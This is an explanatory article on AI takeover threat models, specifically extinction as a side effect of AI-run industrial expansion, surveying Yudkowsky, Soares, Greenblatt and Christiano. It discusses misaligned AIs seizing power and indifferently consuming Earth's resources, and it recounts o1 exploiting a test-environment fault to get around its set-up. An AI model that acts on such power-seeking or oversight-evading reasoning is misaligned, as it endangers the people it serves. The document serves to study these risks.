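# Human extinction as a side effect of AI-driven industrial expansion

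## What the claim is, and the energy figures behind it

Side-effect extinction is the death of all humans from activity that had some other aim. In the AI scenario people worry about, advanced AI systems run factories that build more factories, power stations and computers. This industry grows until Earth is too hot, too dark, or too short of farmland or breathable air for people to survive. This could happen without anyone firing a weapon and without the AI systems being hostile to people.

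Human extinction as a side effect would resemble what happens when engineers dam a river and flood a valley. Animals that cannot get out drown, though nobody wanted them dead, and the reservoir would work just as well if they had all escaped. By contrast, an AI that kills for power, for example by spreading a deadly disease so that nobody can switch it off, needs the deaths, and its plan partly fails if people survive.

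Ryan Greenblatt makes the same distinction in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He considers a takeover in which misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals differ from what their developers intended, gain effectively all power over Earth's civilization. These AIs might kill people to win or keep that power, or because they want people dead for its own sake, which he thinks is unlikely. They might also expand their industry and care too little about people to protect them from the results. Greenblatt calls his numbers speculative, but he guesses that a takeover would bring a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He puts extinction through industrial expansion alone at 15 percent, so by his estimates the side effect is a larger danger than deliberate killing.

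Greenblatt's category of industrial expansion does not quite match the definition used here. It includes killing people who mildly get in the way, which is deliberate killing in the ordinary sense. He also assumes a takeover, but rival companies or states could in principle ruin the planet with no one in overall control. Ruining the planet would not necessarily cause human extinction either, since, as he notes, an AI might boil the oceans and still keep some humans alive in a shelter.

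### Four physical routes

Industry could make Earth unlivable in four main ways.

- **Heat.** Nearly all the energy that machines use finally turns into waste heat, and enough of it would warm the surface beyond what people and crops can stand.
- **Lost sunlight.** Solar collectors in space could catch so much of the Sun's light that too little reached Earth to keep it warm and its plants alive.
- **Land and air taken by industry.** Mines, factories and power plants could spread over the farmland that feeds people, and industrial processes could use up or foul the air.
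- **Living matter consumed.** Machines that copy themselves could use plants, animals and soil life as material or fuel, a process known as ecophagy.

### Where the energy goes

Most of the argument relies on the same few energy figures. All of them are in watts, which measure the rate of energy flow. One watt is one joule per second.

The International Astronomical Union (2015) sets the Sun's nominal output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ W. At Earth's distance, each square metre that directly faces the Sun receives 1,361 W. Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same width but has four times the disc's surface area, so the average over the whole planet, including the night side, is about 340 W per square metre. Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the planet receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W in total, or one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

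According to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, clouds, airborne particles and bright ground reflect about 29 percent of incoming sunlight back to space. Land, sea and air absorb the rest, about 240 W per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W over the whole Earth.

Human energy use looks tiny beside this. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). That averages 1.9 × 10¹³ W, or less than 0.04 W per square metre of the Earth's surface. Computing accounts for very little of it so far. Data centres used about 788 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. That is an average of 9 × 10¹⁰ W, about half a percent of the human total.

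Earth sheds heat by radiating infrared light to space, and a warmer body radiates faster. According to NASA, doubling a body's temperature, measured from absolute zero, multiplies its radiation by sixteen. At a steady temperature, the energy coming in equals the energy going out, a state called energy balance. When a new source of heat is added, more energy comes in than goes out, so the surface warms and radiates more until the two flows match again. A constant extra source therefore leaves the planet at a higher but steady temperature, except that a hot and very moist atmosphere can lose the ability to radiate heat as fast as it arrives.

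Machines add to the inflow through their waste heat. The think tank Ember notes in its foreword to the Energy Institute's review that about two-thirds of the world's energy supply escapes as heat without doing anything useful. The remaining third drives wheels, lights rooms and runs processors, but friction and electrical resistance turn most of that into heat too. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025), a study of how growing energy use would warm Earth-like planets, therefore treats waste heat as roughly equal to energy use.

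How much heat energy use adds to the Earth depends on the source. Coal, gas and nuclear power release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, and power beamed down from space would also add heat. A solar panel on the ground mostly captures sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers.

### Counting in doublings

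An industry that builds its own means of production grows by compounding, so a doubling time describes its growth better than a yearly amount does. The doubling time is how long its stock of machines or its energy use takes to double. Ten doublings multiply energy use by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million.

Earth absorbs about 6,400 times as much energy from sunlight as humans now use, so human energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to match it.

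| Energy flow | Watts | Doublings from today's human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 12.7 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13.2 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44.2 |

When waste heat grows by repeated doubling, most of the increase comes in the last few doublings. Balbi and Lingam cite a figure of 2.7 W per square metre for the extra warming effect of human greenhouse gases, against about 0.04 W for waste heat. Waste heat would need about six doublings to match that greenhouse effect, and fewer than seven more to equal all the sunlight the planet absorbs. Five doublings before that point, it would still be only 3 percent of absorbed sunlight, so anyone who judged the danger by the heat already present would see little of it until late.

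Mistakes in the starting figures hardly matter by comparison. If today's energy use were twice as high, the number of doublings would fall by one.

How soon human energy use would match the sunlight Earth absorbs depends on how fast it grows. World energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, according to the Energy Institute, which means it has doubled about every 29 years. At that rate, it would match absorbed sunlight in about 370 years. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7 percent, it would take more than 500 years. If automated industry doubled every year instead, it would take less than thirteen. These calculations don't show which rate is realistic, and much of the dispute over side-effect extinction is about that question.

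### Where the ideas came from

The physical ideas grew up in astronomy, climate science and nanotechnology, among people who were mostly thinking about something other than AI.

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked how astronomers might detect intelligent life elsewhere. He observed that industry growing at 1 percent a year expands a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, a very short time compared with the life of a star. He argued that population pressure would eventually drive a technical species to surround its star with structures that used all its light. Such a structure would look dark from outside but glow in the infrared, because the captured starlight must leave as heat. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* points out that science fiction of the 1930s already described rebuilding a planetary system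 for energy, but the idea came to be named after Dyson. The most relevant form here is the Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Dyson said he was not predicting this for our own solar system.

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko brought waste heat into the discussion. In a 1969 paper quoted by Balbi and Lingam, he drew on his 1961 calculation to argue that if energy use kept growing as it then was, human heat production would rival the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years. In *The Influence of Man on the Climate* (1972), he considered growth rates of 4 to 10 percent a year and warned of a "heat barrier" to the further growth of energy use. His main projection assumed 6 percent, roughly the rate at the time, which would double energy use every twelve years. Growth has since been much slower, so the barrier is further off than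 he feared.

Budyko also thought people would probably change their economic activity before it seriously harmed them. That was a sensible expectation, because people have to live in the climate they make. An AI-run industry might not depend on a climate that suits humans, in which case the usual reason to stop would be gone.

The fear that machines could consume the living world goes back to engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones, that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this the gray goo problem. Robert Freitas proposed a more exact name, "global ecophagy", in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. Drexler later tried to calm the fear he had helped to start. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper on safe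 manufacturing by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and described the fear of gray goo as "overactive".

### Four views, and where they part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, expect human extinction by default. They think that if a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, including engineering and strategy) were truly indifferent to people, it would destroy them because it could use Earth's energy and matter. Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the example of the energy stored in living things, which an AI could burn to do whatever it was going to do "better or faster".

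Greenblatt thinks a slight motive to spare humans would prevent their extinction, since keeping them alive would probably slow the industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach.

The two sides disagree less about how much energy an AI would give up by sparing Earth than about whether it would have a motive to do so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts that Earth's share of sunlight is minute, but replies that a billionaire does not hand out $77 merely because he would never miss it. In the transcript of his Bankless podcast interview, he agrees that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. But he doubts that anyone could build in that fraction, which he considers as hard as making an AI care fully.

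Another view requires no takeover. In a multipolar world, where many AI systems or AI-run firms and states hold power and none controls the rest, each might keep expanding because any that held back would lose ground, until together they made Earth unlivable. Greenblatt allows for a similar outcome as an exception to his own argument, because AIs in an industrial race might fail to coordinate, and sparing humans might use up a substantial share of each AI's resources.

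The most sceptical view is that industrial growth will stay too slow, or reach its limits too early, to threaten human survival. Energy use over the past 75 years fits this view, but factories needed human workers throughout that period.

The disagreements come down to a handful of questions:

- How much heat, darkness or lost farmland would kill everyone, and not only most people?
- What would waste heat, solar collectors in space, the conversion of land and self-replicating machines each do to Earth, and how large would the industry have to be before they did it?
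- How short could the doubling time of an automated industry become, and for how many doublings could it last?
- What is the delay cost, meaning the loss to an AI, by its own goals, if it expands later or more slowly in order to keep humans alive?
- Would AIs have even a slight motive to pay that cost, and could rivals agree to pay it together?

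## The view that an indifferent superintelligence would destroy Earth's habitability by default

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building AI that is smarter than humans at everything, as The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises it. They make the case about Earth's resources in the book's online supplement and in two essays, Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) and Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). It comes down to four steps:

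1. At least one superintelligence will have goals that a little more energy or matter always serves a little better.
2. Earth has energy and matter that this AI could use, and they are close at hand, because the AI starts out here.
3. Keeping Earth habitable means leaving some of that energy and matter alone and letting sunlight through to the planet. This costs the AI something, even if it is very little.
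4. An AI with no wish to preserve humans gets nothing in return for that cost, so it does not pay it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI might see humans as a threat, since people could build a rival superintelligence, but killing them for that reason would be deliberate.

### What the Arnault analogy is meant to refute

Yudkowsky wrote his essay to argue against one claim, that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. He says this claim is common among "e/accs" (effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible). His analogy is that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, would not hand out $77, which is about the same share of his $170 billion fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output.

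Readers of the essay objected that Arnault does give to charity. One put the total at around $100 million, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky replies that general generosity isn't enough. If Arnault gave $77 each to random purposes until his money ran out, he would fund fewer than three billion of them. There are far more possible purposes than that, so any particular one would almost certainly get nothing unless he wanted to fund it. Yudkowsky concludes that the outcome depends almost entirely on what Arnault wants, rather than on the size of his fortune.

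A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's figures 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore keep them alive with far fewer resources than our solar system has, but an AI that didn't want this would have no reason to do it even with more.

Another reader thought the analogy unfair because humans would not be asking for a gift. If you had founded a company that earned you $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built his whole fortune on it, many people in his place would agree to let you keep your $77. This is closer to humanity's real position, but this appeal would persuade only someone with a sense of fairness or gratitude, and Yudkowsky doubts that the AI would have one.

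### Why at least one AI would keep expanding

An AI might stop striving once it is comfortable, as many people do. Yudkowsky's first answer is that companies would keep building other AIs. Similarly, people who retire after their first million don't stop others, such as Elon Musk, from pursuing more. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some other firm would continue.

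Yudkowsky also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which the company tested on a computer security exercise. A fault in the test set-up had stopped the target program from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a second fault gave it access to the system that launched the targets. It then started a fresh copy of the target with a command that printed out the secret text it was meant to steal. Yudkowsky compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn although it feels no passion for winning. Someone could build a version that let its opponent take a pawn once it was sure to win, but he says that would not be simpler.

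A reader offered HexHex, a program trained to play the board game Hex, as a counterexample. Its developers rewarded it for winning but not for winning quickly, and they had trouble getting it to finish games it had already won. So a trained system can stop pressing its advantage once its goal is secure. The o1 case doesn't show otherwise, because going to great lengths to capture one piece of text is very different from always seeking more.

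Much therefore depends on whether an AI's goals would ever be fully secure. In the supplement section *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they probably wouldn't be. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface but won't go home and stockpile oxygen, because the need for air is limited. The same diver's wish to make the world better may have no limit, and one unlimited wish is enough to leave the diver always wanting more. An AI with many goals could therefore be fully satisfied only if every one of them could be. Even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could spend extra energy checking that the car was red and building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

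But the benefit of each extra check shrinks as the AI approaches certainty. An AI with no reason to stop would still keep checking, though even a faint reason to stop might outweigh such a small benefit.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy any unintended wants an AI might have that would take very little to satisfy. It presents this as most promising when these wants are the main way the AI departs from what its developers intended. It concedes that if the AI also wanted to disempower the developers, satisfying its other wants would leave it free to concentrate on that. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a single unsatisfied goal is enough.

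*Can we just make it lazy?* argues that even a lazy AI would be dangerous. It imagines a person who hates work and sees an easy way to create a tireless servant. In the technical version of the argument, a "satisficing" AI accepts any plan that is good enough rather than looking for the best one. Building a second AI that does look for the best plan is good enough, so the first AI's goals don't rule it out.

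That shows only that a lazy AI might build a tireless one. The lazy AI would have many other good-enough plans, and its developers could try to train it not to build a tireless successor. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that such training would yield "something like a surface patch", which would fail as the AI became smarter and began to modify itself. They think a mind that just pushes toward its goal has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little and also avoids building anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, not as a proven result.

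Yudkowsky argues that ordinary AI development will not produce only easygoing superintelligences, and that the solution is a treaty to shut down superintelligence development everywhere. But even if one AI wanted to expand without limit, it would not necessarily decide Earth's fate, because easygoing AIs could have the strength, and some reason, to restrain it.

The danger may not require unlimited expansion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI content with a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and that the most direct way to reach the others might be to extract so much from Earth that nobody could live here. This version of their argument depends on an engineering question, which is how much industry an AI would need on Earth before it moved into space.

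### Taking Earth as well as everything else

An AI might find it easier to collect sunlight and cool its computers in space than on Earth. Soares thinks this would not save anyone, because the AI can use both space and Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the way people treat chimpanzees. People have plenty of other land, and many care about chimpanzees, but they keep clearing chimpanzee habitat because they can have that land too. By this reasoning, Earth is safe from an indifferent AI only if its resources are worth less than the effort of collecting them.

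Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a small mathematical model of this reasoning. They divide the universe into *n* regions and give an agent a score for the final state of each. The agent picks whatever plan makes the total as high as possible:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens, as it would be for the region where humans live if the agent did not care about them. Actions in a region can use up resources or produce them. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that may use up resources at first but produces more than it used by the end, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make.

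Suppose an agent can gain more resources from the human region than it spends getting them, and the surplus would let it achieve a higher total utility in other regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from the human region. This holds however many resources the other regions contain, as long as the extra resources still have some use.

Taking resources could mean only putting up one solar panel, so the theorem alone does not show that Earth would become uninhabitable. A toy example in the same paper comes closer to showing this. Each region is a string of bits, and the agent can burn a bit for energy or use energy to flip a bit to the value it prefers. When the agent is indifferent to a region and has enough bits to flip elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one.

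The model's agent always finds the best possible plan, which no real system can do. The agent values only the final state of the universe, so delay itself does not matter to it. The model also treats rivals crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge the first and last of these limits, but reply that a powerful system that only approximates such an agent would very likely strip the same region of resources if it could work out how.

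### Why trade might not protect people

If the sunlight Earth needs is so cheap, perhaps people could buy it. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to offer some hope, because it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs six hours of labour to make ten hot dogs and four to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. If each country makes thirty hot dogs and thirty buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades thirty buns for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, they end up with the same food but work only 25 and 45 hours.

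Yudkowsky accepts the law of comparative advantage but denies that it would protect humans. It shows that both sides can gain more by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger side gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. To keep their sunlight through trade, humans would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than whatever the AI could make from the same sunlight, which he thinks would be rather odd. Horses could still do some work after cars arrived, but some were sent to glue factories because their work was not always worth the hay they ate.

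*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives a different reason from Yudkowsky's for why the horses were in trouble. Ricardo's traders own themselves, so either can refuse a deal and live on what it makes at home. Horses belonged to people who decided what happened to them. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted to divide the work between the two countries efficiently, but the fate of the Portuguese would have depended on what he wanted for them. This is a better account of the danger than Yudkowsky's because it identifies the underlying problem as ownership and power, and treats low wages as only a symptom.

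The optimistic case also depends on ownership. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so the two can specialise and trade. It also argues that humans will control the wealth AI creates. *On comparative advantage and AGI* responds to the argument about trade by pointing out that no law of economics keeps pay above what a person needs to live. People who owned enough could buy food without working, but only while AIs respected their property.

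Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought AIs would respect humanity's claim to Earth, because fighting usually takes more resources than trading. Even much stronger neighbours rarely invade countries that have almost no army. Others answered that a superintelligence could develop technology that let it seize Earth using almost no resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model gives some support to each side. Their agent trades when trading brings in more than force would, but they think this would hold only while the machine was not much more powerful than the whole human race.

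### No concern for humans, or only a little

The billionaire in Yudkowsky's analogy does not care about you at all, but the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares also covers an AI that cares slightly. Let *d* be the gap between the agent's scores for the best and worst states of the human region, which is the most that the region's fate can matter to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent still takes resources there if its gain from doing so, *v* − *u*, is greater than *d*. If that gain is also tiny, as Greenblatt argues, the theorem does not rule out the agent leaving the region alone.

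Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued this point in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he judged that they give more than a millionth of their concern to kindness toward weaker creatures. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed confident to him that an AI would give less than a trillionth, and he found it striking that they were so sure of a millionfold difference. Another reader asked why an AI with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of cruelty, but Christiano had limited his claim to whether an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

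Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They guess that AIs will not pick up a preference for every idea in their training data, and that any concern for humans an AI did pick up would probably not last once it began to reflect on and modify itself. They also think that an AI that did care would be unlikely to care in the right way. An AI that slightly wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, or scan everyone's brain and keep only the digital copies.

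Every living human would die in some of those futures. In others, people would survive under strange or miserable conditions, which would be a catastrophe but not extinction. The reply is therefore a stronger argument against expecting a good future than for expecting everyone to die. Yudkowsky and Soares leave some room for survival, writing in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that they "mostly expect" a superintelligence to kill us, "but only mostly".

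An AI that didn't care about people might also leave Earth alone if it reliably refused to seize power. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers it more likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do that an AI with alien motives could be this reliable, but it calls relying on that "extremely dangerous".

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a discussion begun after Yudkowsky's essay appeared, describes the exchange with Christiano over slight concern as unresolved. According to one answer there, the outcome depends on how an AI becomes misaligned. Economic pressure and a race between developers would be more likely to produce systems that cared about human welfare alongside other things, and such a system might leave a gap in its solar collectors for Earth. An AI with arbitrary goals would place no value on people, so only trade, threats or compromise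 could save them, and a superintelligence would not need to trade with them or fear their threats.

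## The view that sparing humans is cheap enough for a slight motive to suffice

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if misaligned AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks sparing humans would take so few of the AIs' resources that even slight concern for people would probably be enough.

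Christiano had already made much of this argument in a comment on Soares's essay. He wanted Soares to put numbers on the question, and guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought people would spend far more than that on goals such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, but he considered pure indifference a less likely cause than war between AIs, weak AIs that had to kill people to win, or AI goals that conflicted with human survival.

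Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI that was utterly indifferent, and that he had argued elsewhere that AIs would be.

### The price is mostly time

Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them. He estimates that this loss would be well under a billionth but shows no calculation.

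*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* illustrates how much a billionth is by putting the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, so that a billionth would be four galaxies. If each had a hundred billion stars, as ours does, that would be 400 billion stars, and the Sun is tiny by comparison. Greenblatt accordingly treats what an AI would lose by giving humans a whole star, after the first few decades, as negligible compared with what it would lose from the initial delay. Much of the argument about whether an AI would spare Earth a little sunlight is therefore about the smaller of the two losses.

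Christiano also guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He added that if AI developed as abruptly as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which he found implausible, the delay would be only hours or days. An AI that can build everything faster can also build shelters faster, so sparing people would delay a more powerful AI less.

### Preserving Earth, sheltering people or scanning them

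Greenblatt ranks three ways of sparing humans by how much an AI would have to give up for each. It would give up the least by keeping humans only as uploads, which are scans of their brains run as computer programs.

| What the AI keeps | Likely delay | Share of eventual resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Probably under a billionth |
| Physical humans in shelters | Very likely under 1 year, probably under 1 month | Probably well under a billionth |
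| Uploads only | Time to gather and scan everyone | Perhaps a trillionth, or less |

To shelter people, an AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters. It would then move everyone in, pausing its expansion where necessary so that environmental damage did not kill them first, and finish expanding afterwards. Preserving Earth would take longer because the AI would have to expand more in space.

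An AI that wanted only to keep humans alive would have no reason to provide more than a shelter, so it might still destroy the biosphere. One reader of Redwood Research's notes pointed out that if the AI also cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, it would have to keep whole ecosystems going, which would take much more of its resources.

Uploading humans may burden an AI almost as much as sheltering them. In the discussion under his notes, Greenblatt says that scanning everyone would cause about as much delay as sheltering them, and he regards delay as the main burden of both.

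Uploads also make it less clear what counts as extinction. Greenblatt does not count an upload as a death if the person agreed to it or would be content with it on reflection. Some of the futures he counts as survival might therefore have no living human bodies. He doubts this affects his numbers much, because an AI that cared what people wanted could keep them physically alive using only slightly more resources.

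### What it means to care slightly

A reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer that humans live but want another galaxy far more.

Greenblatt replied that he means something stronger than a mild preference. The AI he has in mind would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to keep humans alive, even if it became enormously rich.

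Let *R* be everything the AI could eventually reach, and let *c* be the fraction of *R* it loses by sparing humans.

- An AI that would pay up to a fixed amount *p* spares them only if *p* > *cR*.
- An AI that would pay up to a fixed share *s* of whatever it has spares them if *s* > *c*.

The first AI becomes less likely to spare anyone as the number of reachable galaxies grows, while the second AI's decision stays the same. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is like the first AI, because the human region can matter to it only by a fixed amount.

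Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's own site, gave an example of an AI that might slow its expansion for people's sake. It loses one point for each human it kills and gains a thousand points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would therefore lose it as many points as it gains from eight million stars. That is more than enough reason to spare the solar system, but the AI would let everyone die if saving them meant giving up a billionth of the reachable universe, which is about 400 billion stars. It would spare people only if doing so meant giving up less than about one part in 50 trillion of the reachable universe's stars.

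Christiano's $100 is both a tiny share of human wealth and a tiny sum, so it doesn't show which kind of caring humans have. Greenblatt gives a more useful example. He says even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But this thought experiment is about humans, and his critics reply that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share the human habit of treating huge quantities much like small ones. Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would not spare humans, but he doesn't think it's obvious that advanced AIs would be like that.

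### How Greenblatt reaches 15 percent

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion after a takeover goes like this:

1. There is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive.
2. There is about a 20 percent chance that a small motive is not enough. Multiplying 85 percent by the remaining 80 percent gives 68 percent, which he rounds to 70.
3. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance of a large motive, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. This would usually be enough, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15.
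4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which improves people's chances a little more.

He ends with about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, which includes his 15 percent for extinction.

The motive in the first step could come from the AI's own preferences, from the chance of later meeting aliens who would trade for living humans, or from acausal trade, in which parties that can never communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices.

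These numbers are one person's judgments, from notes he calls "pretty low-effort". The first number, the chance that AIs would have a motive to spare people, matters most. His adjusted figures give about a 28 percent chance that no motive protects people, before the small correction in the last step. That would rise to 40 percent if the chance that a small motive fails doubled from 15 to 30 percent, and to 57 percent if the chance of having a motive fell from 85 to 50 percent. A change of one percentage point in either figure has the same effect, but people disagree far more about whether AIs would have a motive than about whether it would be enough.

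The extinction figure may depend even more heavily on the first step. Greenblatt does not explain how he gets from 25 percent to 15, but an 85 percent chance of a motive leaves a 15 percent chance of none, and he concedes that everyone would die in that case. If his figure comes from this, anyone who thinks AIs are unlikely to care at all should expect extinction.

In the discussion under his notes, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent, and of something like extinction to perhaps 25 percent. He gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to devote more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would give them a reason to do so, provided they cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If these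 two chances were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be about 84 percent. He accepts that they are linked, which lowers the figure, and the conditions on trade lower it further.

### When a slight motive would fail

Greenblatt's 20 percent covers three kinds of failure. The first is that the AI is impatient, so it might lose much more than a millionth of everything it values if it is delayed by a month. Even an AI that valued each year only 1 percent less than the year before would lose about 0.08 percent by waiting a month, which is more than 800 times Greenblatt's threshold.

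Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs would be less likely to take over, because they would have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans. That is a good answer for a very impatient AI, but an AI that discounted the future by 1 percent a year would find a takeover almost as attractive as a perfectly patient AI would. Mild impatience could therefore make his 20 percent figure too low.

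Humanity might also die because AIs could not agree to slow an industrial race. Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

The remaining possibility is that an AI wants to keep humans alive but never gets around to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do well on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, partly because even these take some effort to organise. He thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might handle such priorities better, and he considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

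Even if a slight motive were enough to prevent side-effect extinction, it would do little to stop deliberate killing. An AI that needed to kill people to win power would have a much stronger reason to do so than avoiding a month's delay. Industrial expansion could also lead to deliberate killing. People who saw an industry heating the oceans would probably fight it, and an AI that had been willing to shelter them might then kill them as enemies.

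### Critics who expect more deaths

The reader who proposed the points system put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With Greenblatt's other figures unchanged, people would be unprotected about 90 percent of the time. The reader's main reason was that developers would have to get a great deal right before a superintelligence cared about humans in a way that humans would recognise, and developers who managed that would probably have prevented the takeover too. A takeover is therefore evidence that their efforts failed badly. This is a serious objection to the 85 percent figure, but it applies best to concern that developers deliberately train into an AI. Greenblatt thinks a small amount of concern could appear even if developers made no serious effort beyond what is commercially useful.

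In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if an AI would devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to people, its other preferences would distort its preference for preserving them. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them.

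Greenblatt thinks an AI could instead care about what existing people want, as humans do to some extent with weaker creatures. One reader answered that this generalises from a single example. That objection is a good reason to be unsure whether AIs would be like us, but it gives little support to near-certainty that they would not.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* accepts that the first powerful AIs might be fairly kind and might agree to protect Earth, but guesses that most biological humans would still die, or gradually die out, 10 to 80 years later. AIs that grabbed more resources would make more copies of themselves, so later generations would care less and less about anything that slowed them down. Decades are a long time for minds that think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. The essay says AIs could prevent this by agreeing on permanent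 safeguards while those that still cared were strong enough to enforce them. Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so to prevent extinction by his definition, a slight motive would have to last through all those generations of AIs.

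## The view that competing AI economies could kill humans without any takeover

An AI with no rivals could delay its industrial expansion by a month for people's sake and lose almost nothing, but if it had rivals, it might lose its place to one that did not wait. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that a fast industrial expansion would happen even if most AIs did not want it, as long as some did and the rest neither reached an agreement with them nor fought them.

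Some researchers think this kind of competition could kill everyone even if no AI ever set out to seize power.

### From customer service to starvation

The most explicit account comes from Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at Toronto. They use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort the ways AI could bring it about by who, if anyone, intends to kill. In one of their scenarios nobody does:

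1. Companies hand their correspondence and customer service to language models, which are more capable and patient than human staff.
2. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. People make friends with them, and many come to believe that they are sentient, partly because some robots have been trained to argue that they are.
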